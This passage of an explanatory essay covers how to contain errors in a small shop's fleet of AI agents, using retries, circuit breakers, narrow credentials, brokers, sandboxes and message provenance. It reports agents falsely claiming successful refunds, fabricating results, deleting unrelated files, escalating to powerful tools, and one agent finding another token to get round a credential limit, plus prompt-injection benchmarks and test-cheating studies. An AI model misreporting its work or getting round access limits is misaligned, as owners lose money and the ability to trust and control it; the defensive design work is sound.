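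Delivering a message twice is dangerous if it asks for a payment. When a request times out, the caller can't tell whether the service never acted or its reply was lost. Amazon's engineers therefore advise against retrying an operation with side effects unless it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The caller can, for example, attach a unique label to each request so that the service recognises a repeat.

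### Limits on calls and spending

These limits work on agents with little change, because they only count things. The agent framework *EffGen* (2026) includes the same timeouts, retries, bulkheads and circuit breakers as an ordinary program that calls web services. Agents need them. *ContinuityBench* (2026) records a retry storm when many AI requests switched at once to a backup provider with a limited quota. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an incident in which a tool returned a malformed reply and the system retried all weekend, at a cost of $2,400.

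Backoff would also have slowed the agents that requested a place in Anthropic's job queue 30 times a second. If each program had doubled its wait between requests, from one second up to a maximum of 64 seconds, it would have made about 60 requests an hour instead of 108,000.

An agent adds another layer of retries, because the model can try again after the surrounding program has stopped. In the shop, the model, that program and the payment software might each try up to four times. Each attempt by one layer can trigger up to four by the next, so a single $105 refund could be attempted 64 times. If every attempt succeeded but the replies were lost, billing would pay the customer 14 times, a total of $1,470, before the $1,500 daily limit stopped it.

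A unique label would reduce this to one payment, as long as the surrounding program builds the label from the order and the customer's email. If Billing made up a new label each time it tried, the payment service would treat every attempt as a new refund.

A spending limit can also act as a bulkhead. If no customer could receive more than $750 a day, the mistaken $1,050 refund would fail and the second customer would get the $600. But the limit blocks refunds only by size, so it would miss smaller errors. If Triage lost the decimal point in "10.50" and recorded $1,050, the payment would fail, but if it made the same mistake with "10.5", the $105 payment would go through.

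Separate allowances for API calls would likewise stop a Reporter stuck in a loop from using up calls that Billing needs. Paul and Nandy tested this kind of isolation on a six-part AI system with deliberately introduced faults. With isolation, the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault fell from 78% to 28%.

They also found that systems with three or more safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. They acknowledge that this is a weak baseline, and O'Reilly's *Stability Patterns*, another extract from Nygard's book, warns against judging a system by how many safeguards it has. The paper's 150 incidents also call for caution. In one, the number 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 and failed an equality test, but Python and TypeScript normally store the two as the same value.

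Timeouts carry over to agents less completely. They free the resources held by a stuck call, but the model still has to respond to the error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that loop, drift from the goal or report a result they never obtained. The shop's records could then show a failed refund as completed. PocketOS's agent responded to a credential problem by looking for another token, so the program that enforces a limit also has to stop the agent from getting around it.

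### What a circuit breaker can count

A circuit breaker works only if it can detect that a call has failed. If the payment service stops answering, the shop's breaker opens after five errors and Billing stops calling it. But when Triage incorrectly records $1,050, no program returns an error, so the breaker counts the call as a success.

Microservices have a milder version of this problem. Nygard contrasts well-behaved errors, such as a refused connection, with "wicked" ones, such as a server that sends one byte a second. Amazon's customer support site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system returned unsuccessful responses. During the October 2025 outage, the system instead returned invalid responses, which the site accepted, and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

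Paul and Nandy classify 51% of their AI incidents as silent, meaning the output was wrong but every health check passed. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In their tests, circuit breakers reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. But Paul and Nandy stress that a breaker must also measure the quality of answers, because most AI failures return a success code.

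Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one, an airline's agent announced a $686 refund that wasn't in the database. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent falsely claimed success in about 47% of failures, or roughly one in ten of all conversations.

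In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, the figure was only 3% of failures. These tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani says more tests are needed to establish the cause. The shop can't rely on its customers to check results, since a customer who was overpaid may not report it.

Asking another model whether the task succeeded didn't help much. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no model that Advani tried as a judge scored above 0.65 on these conversations, because confident closing words misled the judges. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 0.83, but it needs examples of past failures from the same kind of work, and a small shop won't have many.

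A tool can also return a wrong result without the agent making a false claim. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a service whose documentation misnames a filter, so the service ignores it and returns a total for too many records. If Reporter used such a filter to request refunds for one product, it could receive the total for every product and report an alarming rise.

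In that paper's tests, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time, and telling it to inspect each result made little difference. The proposed remedy, SilentGuard, adds checks to the program that runs the agent's tools, so that accepting a result as sound doesn't depend on the model alone. It avoids wrong answers by withholding an answer, but it can't supply the right one. At the shop, the refund would go unpaid and the owner would get a message.

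Passing an error to the model can even produce a more convincing falsehood. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. In one, an error page from a website ended up among the assistant's source material, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of an industry crisis that hadn't happened. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but Wu estimates that people reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, some of which had lasted up to 60 days. The 70% doesn't apply to failures in general, because Wu studied one system and included only incidents that the automated checks had missed at first.

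A monitor that estimates whether a run has failed could give the breaker something to count, but it would often raise false alarms. Suppose Billing makes 1,000 refunds and 10 are wrong. A monitor that catches eight of those and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones raises about 58 alarms, and only about one in seven is real. For this reason, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using such monitors to choose which runs a person should review first.

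Even with a perfect signal, a breaker that opens after five failures lets the first five failures through. That hardly matters when a web page fails to load, but PocketOS lost its database to one request. The half-open state is also awkward, because Billing's trial call would be a real refund. The owner could approve that refund by hand before letting Billing continue without approval.

Holding areas for failed messages have the same weakness. Triage's note would never reach one, because Billing processes it without an error. If Billing falsely reports that it has paid a refund, the queue deletes the request and nobody retries the payment. The queue should wait for confirmation from the payment service, not from Billing. Somebody also has to read the messages in the holding area. A buildup of failed tasks caused 4% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, and the agents that reported cheating in DeepMind's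 experiment wrote to an address that nobody was reading.

### Copies that fail together

Spare copies protect a service from a fault in one machine, such as a broken disk, but not from a fault in the request, so Amazon's engineers limit how many workers a request can reach. Google calls a request that crashes any server that handles it a "query of death". An email that says "105.0" could be the equivalent for Triage, since copies of one model often make the same mistakes and a second copy may also misread the amount as $1,050.

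Shuffle sharding can make silent errors spread further. Suppose the shop grows, runs eight copies of Triage and assigns two to each customer. One customer's misleading email then leaves a false refund rule in the memory of both assigned copies. The share of other customers at risk depends on how the owner paired the copies.

| Arrangement | Both of a customer's copies are affected | At least one is affected |
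|---|---|---|
| Four fixed pairs | 25% | 25% |
| Random pairs from all eight | 3.6% | 46.4% |

If the affected copies crash, customers who still have one working copy can use it, so only the middle column matters and random pairs are much better. If the copies keep running with a false rule, nobody knows to avoid them, so the last column matters more and fixed pairs are safer.

The second reader is more useful if it works differently from the first. A few lines of ordinary code would read "105.0" as 105 every time and could stop the refund if Triage had recorded a different amount. The code would fail on an email that gave the amount as "a hundred and five dollars", which Triage would probably read correctly.

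## Narrowing what each agent's credentials can do

Code that checks a refund against the customer's email is useful only if no agent can make a payment without running it. With the administrator token, any of the shop's four agents could call the payment service directly, so the owner has to replace that token, and can do so in stages.

### Separate accounts and narrower scopes

The first step is to give each agent its own account and token, which keeps their logs separate and lets the owner stop one without stopping the others. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may be able to change data beyond its intended permissions. A managed identity is an account whose secrets the hosting platform stores and renews, so nobody has to paste them into a file.

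The next step is to narrow the scopes. With OAuth, the service decides which scopes exist, and each covers a group of operations such as reading email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an agent whose older type of GitHub token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. GitHub also offers tokens that cover a single repository, but the agent's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write.

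Large companies also request more permissions than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for other services with the smallest set their advertised features required. Six of the connections had broader permissions than necessary. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised only for reading email, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting it.

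Sometimes no available scope fits a task exactly. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes that Google publishes for 517 APIs and finds that a task can have two minimal scopes, neither narrower than the other. To read sales data, Reporter might have to choose between a scope that also covers customer addresses and one that also covers bank details. Google leaves such choices to the developer.

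### Tokens that expire

A forgotten token does no harm once it has expired. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue agents a new short-lived credential for each operation. If Billing makes 20 refunds a day and gets a one-minute token for each, a valid refund token exists for at most 20 minutes a day, or 1.4% of the time. PocketOS's agent could not have used the token it found in an unrelated file if that token had expired.

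Expiry does little to prevent mistakes by the agent meant to hold the token, because Billing can pay $1,050 in well under a minute. The service that issues the tokens also has to recognise Billing, often by a longer-lived secret, and any agent that can read that secret can get new tokens in Billing's name.

### Recording who acts for whom

Token exchange is a standard way to trade one token for another, often narrower, one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define it in a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. A program sends the token server a subject token, which identifies the party it is working for, and may add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. It can also name the target service and the scope it wants. The server checks the request against its own rules and issues a new token.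 For a refund, that token might contain:

- Subject ("sub"): the shop's owner
- Actor ("act"): Billing
- Audience ("aud"): the payment service
- Scope: issue refunds
- Expiry ("exp"): one minute from now

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the token identifies both the owner and Billing. In impersonation, the token identifies only the owner, so the payment service can't detect that an agent is acting. Delegation is much better for a fleet because the service's log can show which agent made each refund.

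A token can also record a chain of actors. If Triage sent Billing a token with a request, and Billing exchanged it, the new token could list Billing as the current actor and Triage as an earlier one. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the payment service must not consider Triage when it decides whether to allow the refund. In the shop, Triage leaves a note in a mailbox and doesn't send a token, so the chain wouldn't include Triage. It would record who delegated authority to Billing but not who supplied the figure of $1,050.

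The original token normally stays valid after an exchange. If Triage exchanges an administrator token for a read-only one, it still has both, so the owner must keep the original away from the agents. Cancelling the original may not cancel the tokens issued from it, which is another reason to give those tokens short lifetimes.

### Restrictions that the holder can't remove

In token exchange, only the server can issue a narrower token. Birgisson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key with a piece of text in such a way that nobody can work back from the result to the key. The server has a secret key K and calculates the first signature, s₀. Each added restriction, or caveat, produces a new signature:

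- s₀ = HMAC(K, the token's identifier)
- sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

Suppose the owner's software holds a refund token and adds two restrictions, "order 4417 only" and "at most $105". It gives Billing the token, the two restrictions and the last signature, s₂. To remove the $105 limit, Billing would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. Billing can still add a third restriction, such as an earlier expiry, before passing the token to a helper. The payment service has K, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check that the refund meets every restriction.

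The limits hold only if Billing never sees the earlier, wider token. The payment service also has to accept macaroons and interpret each restriction, which a small shop can't force it to do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea within a coding agent's software. Before the agent reads any text from the repository, the software sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task. Any helper agents then get permissions derived from that ceiling.

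### A broker that holds the key

A broker is an intermediary that holds the key and makes calls for the agents. It can limit what they do even when the service supports only broad tokens. In MiniScope, the agent submits a plan, and the broker calculates the smallest set of permissions the plan needs and asks the user to approve any new ones. The broker then forwards the permitted calls using the user's credentials, which the agent never sees. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, which used artificial requests based on ten real services, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

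A broker can also check details that scopes don't cover, such as the amount of a refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of two popular agent frameworks and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let an owner choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy. The owner can give the Stripe toolkit a key with restricted permissions, but if those permissions include refunds, the toolkit passes on whatever amount the model supplies.

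Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, approves a call only if it passes all of these checks:

1. The tool is on the owner's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, are on an approved list.
3. The amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. The request has a label that prevents duplicates, if the policy requires one.

The decision doesn't involve a model. An early version still wrongly let through an amount of "NaN", the value programs use for "not a number". NaN is never greater than any number, so a test for amounts above the ceiling didn't catch it.

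### The refund mistake with narrower credentials

The shop's owner can now replace the administrator token as follows.

| Agent | Credentials | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Read-only token for orders, separate tokens for customer records and mail | Look up orders, write records, reply to customers |
| Coder | Token for one repository and its website | Read and write code, publish the website |
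| Billing | Token for orders and payment records, and a token for the broker, which holds the payment key | Edit orders, record payments, request refunds |
| Reporter | Read-only tokens for sales and web traffic, and a mail token that can write only to the owner | Read totals, email the owner |

The broker also refuses any refund larger than the customer's original payment. It should look up that payment in the payment service's own record of the charge, which none of the agents can edit. If it checked the order instead, Billing, which can edit orders, could repeat Triage's reasoning, change the total to $1,050 and pass the check. Relying on the order total would also break Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly.

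| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Triage changes the order from $105 to $1,050 | Blocked, because Triage can only read orders |
| Billing reads Triage's note and tries to refund $1,050 | Blocked, because the customer paid only $105 |
| Billing first changes the order to $1,050, then tries to refund it | The edit succeeds, but the broker blocks the refund |
| A customer who paid $1,400 asks for $105 back, and Triage records $1,050 | The refund goes through |
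| Triage records the correct $105 under another customer's $300 order | The refund goes through, to the wrong person |

In the last two cases, Billing uses a permission it needs, and the amount is plausible for the order. A narrower token can't prevent these errors unless it is limited to the right order and amount, and somebody would have to take those details from the customer's email.

### Limits and approvals

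The owner can still limit how much such errors cost. Suppose the broker pays up to five refunds a day of up to $200 each, and holds any others until the owner approves them. Billing can then misspend at most $1,000 a day without the owner's approval. The $1,050 refund on the $1,400 order would have to wait, but the $105 refund to the wrong customer would still be paid. A correct $600 refund would also have to wait.

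Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting a database. The owner needs to see the original evidence, because if the request for approval shows only Triage's note, the owner has the same false figure as Billing.

People who get too many permission requests may stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. The figure suggests that the requests seldom stop an agent from acting, but it doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

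Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope groups similar operations into one prompt, and one simulated user had to confirm only a quarter as often as with a separate prompt for each operation. But a user who permanently approves a group also approves every later mistake within it. An amount threshold suits the shop better because the owner sees few requests, each for a large sum.

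*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also proposes a way for agents to ask for permission less often. An agent starts with few permissions and can temporarily add more within bounds set by its owner. Each addition uses part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent can see how much a tool would use before choosing it. For example, write permission might use three times as much of the budget as read permission, and admin permission nine times as much as read permission.

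The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of properties, such as reading untrusted text, seeing sensitive data, and being able to change things or send messages outside. An agent with one of these three properties pays 1.5 times the base price, an agent with two pays three times the base price, and the system refuses to grant the third. Triage's ordinary job is to read customers' emails, see their records and write back, so under this rule another agent or a person would have to send the replies. The proposal is untested, and nobody knows whether models would use the prices sensibly.

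### Tests of automatic limits

Writing rules for every task by hand is slow, so several research groups have tried to automate it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn the user's request into rules, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. An ordinary program then blocks every call the rules don't allow. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but one that adds permissions needs approval.

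Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, every request for extra permission was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes there added permissions, so the reviewer had little extra to read.

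The main tests used GPT-4o, which was already old in 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the benefit may be smaller for models that resist attacks better. Shi and colleagues also used Progent to protect a team of seven agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But they applied one set of rules to the whole team, so the test doesn't show what separate permissions for each agent would add.

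A limit stops a forbidden call whether an attacker or a lost decimal point caused it, but honest mistakes are harder to forbid because they resemble the calls the task requires. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved harmful tools that closely resembled the legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. In the shop, a model that read Triage's note might narrow the refund rule to exactly $1,050, so the program would allow the wrong refund and block the right one.

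ScopeGate's tests were much smaller. It blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested his own system with simulated payments, and ten calls are too few to show how often it would wrongly refuse legitimate ones in a real shop.

Restrictions can greatly reduce how much useful work agents complete. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on command-line tasks under restrictions common in large companies, including narrow credentials and limited network access. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. The agents often continued until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, when they could have stopped early. *Permission Denied* confirmed that the tasks were still solvable, so the agents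 were at least partly to blame. The test combined several restrictions, and narrow credentials alone would probably have a smaller effect.

Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to measure drawbacks such as wrongly refused actions and the burden on users. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether Progent or MiniScope would suit a small fleet better.

### Agents that limit themselves

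Even a well-behaved agent may need restricted credentials. If it holds an administrator token, a brief outage could lead it to use permissions it would normally leave alone. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios with no attacker. Each scenario offered three weaker and three more powerful tools, all able to do the job, but the weaker ones sometimes failed with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

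Telling an agent what it is allowed to do helps keep it from overstepping. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and recorded actions that nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took such actions in 17.1% of scenarios when the request didn't state what it was allowed to do, and in none of the same scenarios when the request did. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the study, agents also overstepped less in a framework that asks before continuing.

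A read-only token stops Triage from editing orders even if it loses the instruction not to. Instructions are easy to give, but an agent can lose them, as Summer Yue's agent did when it shortened its context. In tests by Yang and colleagues, telling models to prefer weaker tools also helped less once those tools had failed.

Training had a larger effect, reducing one small model's unnecessary use of powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios with little loss of general ability. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) also trained a small model to use less authority, and concluded that such training doesn't replace permission checks.

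### Standards at the end of 2026

No standard yet covers how an owner should set up access for a fleet of agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible NIST project on the subject. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on questions such as which standards organisations already use and how they should identify agents and audit their actions. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

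Two IETF drafts address gaps in token exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who acts for whom and whether the actor is a person or an agent. This version of the draft expired on 1 November. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors across several exchanges. It expires on 17 December. Both are proposals by individuals, not adopted standards, and neither would trace a number that one agent copies from another's note.

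In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The paper covers approval fatigue, permissions that outlast the user's session, agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that act for several people. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten risks for agentic applications. According to Palo Alto Networks' summary, these include "Identity and Privilege Abuse", which covers stored credentials and inherited roles, and "Cascading Failures", in which a fault or attack spreads between connected agents. An owner can use the list to check for missing protections, but it doesn't specify refund limits or which scopes to grant.

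### The cost of setting it up

A small shop may not have anyone who can run a token server, and none of these studies measured how long an owner would need to set one up. A model could draft the list of permissions, but somebody should check it. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions, they were right 70–83% of the time. Most of their errors granted too much access, which an owner wouldn't notice in daily use.

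The shop can do without most of this machinery. It needs separate tokens with the narrowest scopes its services offer, and a small program that holds the payment key and checks refunds. The owner has to take the administrator token away from all four agents at the same time, because any agent that still has it can bypass that program. The shop can put off token exchange until its agents delegate work to each other and its payment service accepts the resulting tokens.

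## Separating workspaces, repositories and inboxes

The narrower credentials still allow two of the shop's mistakes: the $1,050 refund to a customer who paid $1,400 and wanted $105 back, and the $105 refund to the wrong customer. Both begin with a false note from Triage. To stop errors like these, the owner has to change what the agents share, including the computers they run on.

### A workspace for each agent

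Agents on one computer share its disk, memory and processor, so an agent that fills the disk can stop the others without misusing any credential. A container gives a program its own files and can limit its memory and processor time, but all containers on a computer share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which separates agents more thoroughly but takes more memory. Containers are usually enough to protect against accidental damage, as long as the owner sets the limits and doesn't give every container access to the same folder of passwords.

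Coder also needs a test shop, with its own database and invented customers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists emulated tools among the ways to contain errors. These tools imitate a service so that an agent never touches the real one. With an imitation payment service, a faulty refund page can't move any money. The test machine should hold no production password and have no network route to the live database. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token there that worked everywhere.

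The owner should also test the barrier from inside by trying to open the shop's live database from the test machine. This takes a minute, and the attempt should fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Another company's test environment was misconfigured, and the models could reach the internet.

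Backups belong in a separate account that no agent can log in to. Having the backup program collect copies from the shop is safer than having the shop's machines send them, because sending requires a credential that an agent might find. If the machines must send copies, the credential should allow adding files but not overwriting or deleting them. The owner also needs copies from several dates. If a false order total enters the database on Monday and the owner notices on Friday, the daily backups made in between all contain the error.

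### One thousand agents and one database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger fleet with separate workspaces. Anthropic assigned 1,000 agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so that a computer could check every step. One lead agent gave tasks to the other 999.

Each agent worked in a sandbox on its own lightweight virtual machine, with no internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway, which called the Claude model and passed requests to a shared Git repository and a shared database. Each agent had its own branch and could ask to merge its work into the main branch. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

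Anthropic's safety controls were the sandbox and two kinds of monitoring. A separate check on the mathematics protected the shared code.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and gateway | All the time | Limit agents to the model, the repository and the database |
| Classifier | Before each shell command or file edit | Checks the action before it runs |
| Offline monitor | Outside the live run of commands | Reviews each of the team's actions |
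| Lean and a grader | When an agent submits a proof | Check that the proof is valid |

The sandbox doesn't depend on anyone recognising a mistake, but the classifier and the monitor do. The monitor can reveal a harmful action but, unlike the classifier, can't prevent it.

Lean checks proofs but not the notes that helpers write in the database. If one helper wrongly wrote that a promising approach wouldn't work, the others might abandon it. The database's transactions wouldn't catch the error. They keep simultaneous writes from garbling each other by making each group of changes take effect completely or not at all.

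Anthropic had problems when its agents shared too much and when they shared too little. When it ran about 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. In an earlier project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. Anthropic solved that problem with Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on and shows which ones still need a proof. It also keeps each statement in a separate file, so agents seldom have to edit the same file.

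That earlier project produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), it took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long, or roughly 1.9 million lines.

These measurements don't show that the new arrangement was more efficient. The 1,000 agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that the earlier project had proved. They also used 28,700 agent-hours, compared with about 13,000 for the earlier team if it had 50 agents working throughout. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) doesn't mention the 47 lemmas when it claims that the models formalised the proof "in 30 hours".

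Martin calls the run a toy experiment and says it suggests that such teams can reach ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. The finished proof is good evidence that agents can get a lot done inside a sandbox, but much weaker evidence that the boundaries would stop a harmful action, because a team that never attempted one would produce the same proof.

### Branches, tests and merges

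Two coding agents on separate branches can still interfere with each other if they work in the same folder. When one agent switches branches, Git replaces the files that the other is editing. Each agent therefore needs its own working copy. Git's "worktree" feature creates several working copies of one repository, but they share some data, including the list of changes set aside with the "stash" command, so one agent could restore another's unfinished work by mistake. Separate clones, which are complete copies of the repository, avoid this.

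The owner can then protect the main branch, so that the hosting service rejects direct pushes and merges only changes that have passed tests and review. This works only if Coder's token can't change the protection rules.

Tests on each branch don't catch the collisions Hall describes, because each change passes on its own against the current main branch. A merge queue catches them by testing each change together with those ahead of it. If the second change fails when tested on top of the first, the queue merges the first and sends the second back.

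If the tests take ten minutes, testing one change at a time limits the queue to six changes an hour. The queue could instead test four together and retest them one by one only if the group fails. If each change has an independent 5% chance of failing, the group passes 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and four changes need an average of 1.74 test runs.

Very large fleets also strain Git. Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, found that Git's locks block too much of a repository at once for hundreds of agents to work in it. Its agents peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour on Git and 1,000 a second on a replacement the company built. At the higher rate, 600,000 commits would arrive during a ten-minute test. A small fleet doesn't have this problem and can keep using Git.

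Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a setup closer to the shop's. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that works on eight repositories, fixing failed tests and writing features he has requested. The agent opens pull requests, and Holloran reviews and merges them. The next session builds on whatever he has accepted, so he can catch an error before more work builds on it, but every change has to wait for his review.

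A bad test makes a test suite a weaker barrier. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, responded to a Harvard study in which 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. He planted an approved test hack in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5% in the same conditions, but no run removed it either. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code. His test covers one agent and one planted hack, so it can't settle the disagreement with the Harvard study, but it is a good reason to have a person approve changes to the tests.

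If a bad change gets through, Git's "revert" command adds a new change that cancels it and keeps the history. Willison quotes a developer working on a game whose agents can undo exactly the change that broke something in 30 seconds, and who breaks things on purpose to test recovery. Willison has trouble imagining this approach for software with higher stakes than a game. Reverting code doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. If Coder's wrong prices were live for three hours, reverting them would correct the next order but not the ones customers had already paid for.

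### Messages that identify their source

Each agent should have its own email address, so that a reader can tell who wrote a message. The mail server should accept messages from Triage's address only when the sender has logged in as Triage. A signature typed by the agent isn't enough, because any agent can type any name. The standard signatures that mail servers add to outgoing email identify the sending domain, so they can show that a message came from the shop but not which agent wrote it.

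Fixed formats make a message easier to check. Anthropic found that agents work together well when inputs and outputs are clearly defined, and a refund request is easy to define. Triage's mistaken request might look like this:

| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Triage | Mail server |
| Order | 4417 | Triage |
| Amount | $1,050.00 | Triage |
| Source | The customer's email, by its message number | Triage |
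| Exact words | "refund of 105.0" | Triage, and a program confirms that they appear in the email |
| Status | Unverified | Checking program |

Comparing the amount with the exact words of the email would catch the error, which a format check alone would miss because $1,050.00 is a valid amount. A few lines of code can read "105.0" as 105, compare it with the amount, and hold the request if they differ. They can also compare the customer's email address with the one on the order, which would usually catch a refund to the wrong person. If the email contains two amounts, as in "I paid $1,400, please refund $105", the program can't determine which one the customer wants and should hold the request for the owner.

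This check depends on the original email staying unchanged. Triage's permission to reply to customers may also let it edit or delete messages, so the server should copy each incoming email to an archive that no agent can change.

The source and status fields are provenance labels. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that a stored memory also record when an agent wrote it, what later used it, whether it conflicts with newer evidence, and when somebody declared it invalid. Such labels can show when records agree only because they share a source. In the original shop, the order and the note both listed $1,050. If both had also recorded Triage's reading of the same email as their source, a program could have counted them as one piece of evidence.

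*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested labels in chains of five stages. Its framework stores what a claim asserts separately from its source, evidence, history and level of support. This preserved the claims' meaning better than passing on plain text, and led to fewer unsupported additions. Separate storage should also keep doubts about a claim from being lost when an agent condenses its memory, as long as the program doesn't let the model rewrite the status field.

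The framework doesn't verify claims or stop agents from passing them on, so the shop also needs a quarantine, a separate list of unverified requests that Billing can't read. If a request matches the email, the checking program moves it to Billing's list. Otherwise, the program sends it to the owner. As in the message checker from Xie and colleagues, the important step is to hold a claim back rather than only label it.

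### Undoing what an agent has done

Some mistakes will still get through, so the owner also needs ways to reverse them. The easiest way is to stage changes, so that an agent prepares an action and something else carries it out later. The shop could hold outgoing email for half an hour and pay all refunds at five o'clock. A delay helps only if a person or a program checks the actions in the meantime.

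For changes to records, an undo log stores the old value, the new value, who made the change and when. If Billing changes the total of a $105 order to $1,050, a program can use the log to restore the old total. It should first check that the total is still $1,050, or it might overwrite a later correction. This is more precise than restoring Monday's backup, which would also remove every genuine order placed since.

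A payment needs a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the first. The shop could ask the customer to return $945, but the customer might refuse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Planarian that restores local files from a saved copy and runs recorded compensating actions on outside services. It works only if those actions exist and succeed. Once somebody has read an email, a second email can correct a wrong figure but can't undo the disclosure of a secret. The shop should therefore use delays and approvals most for messages and payments, which it can't reliably take back.

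### Rolling back an agent

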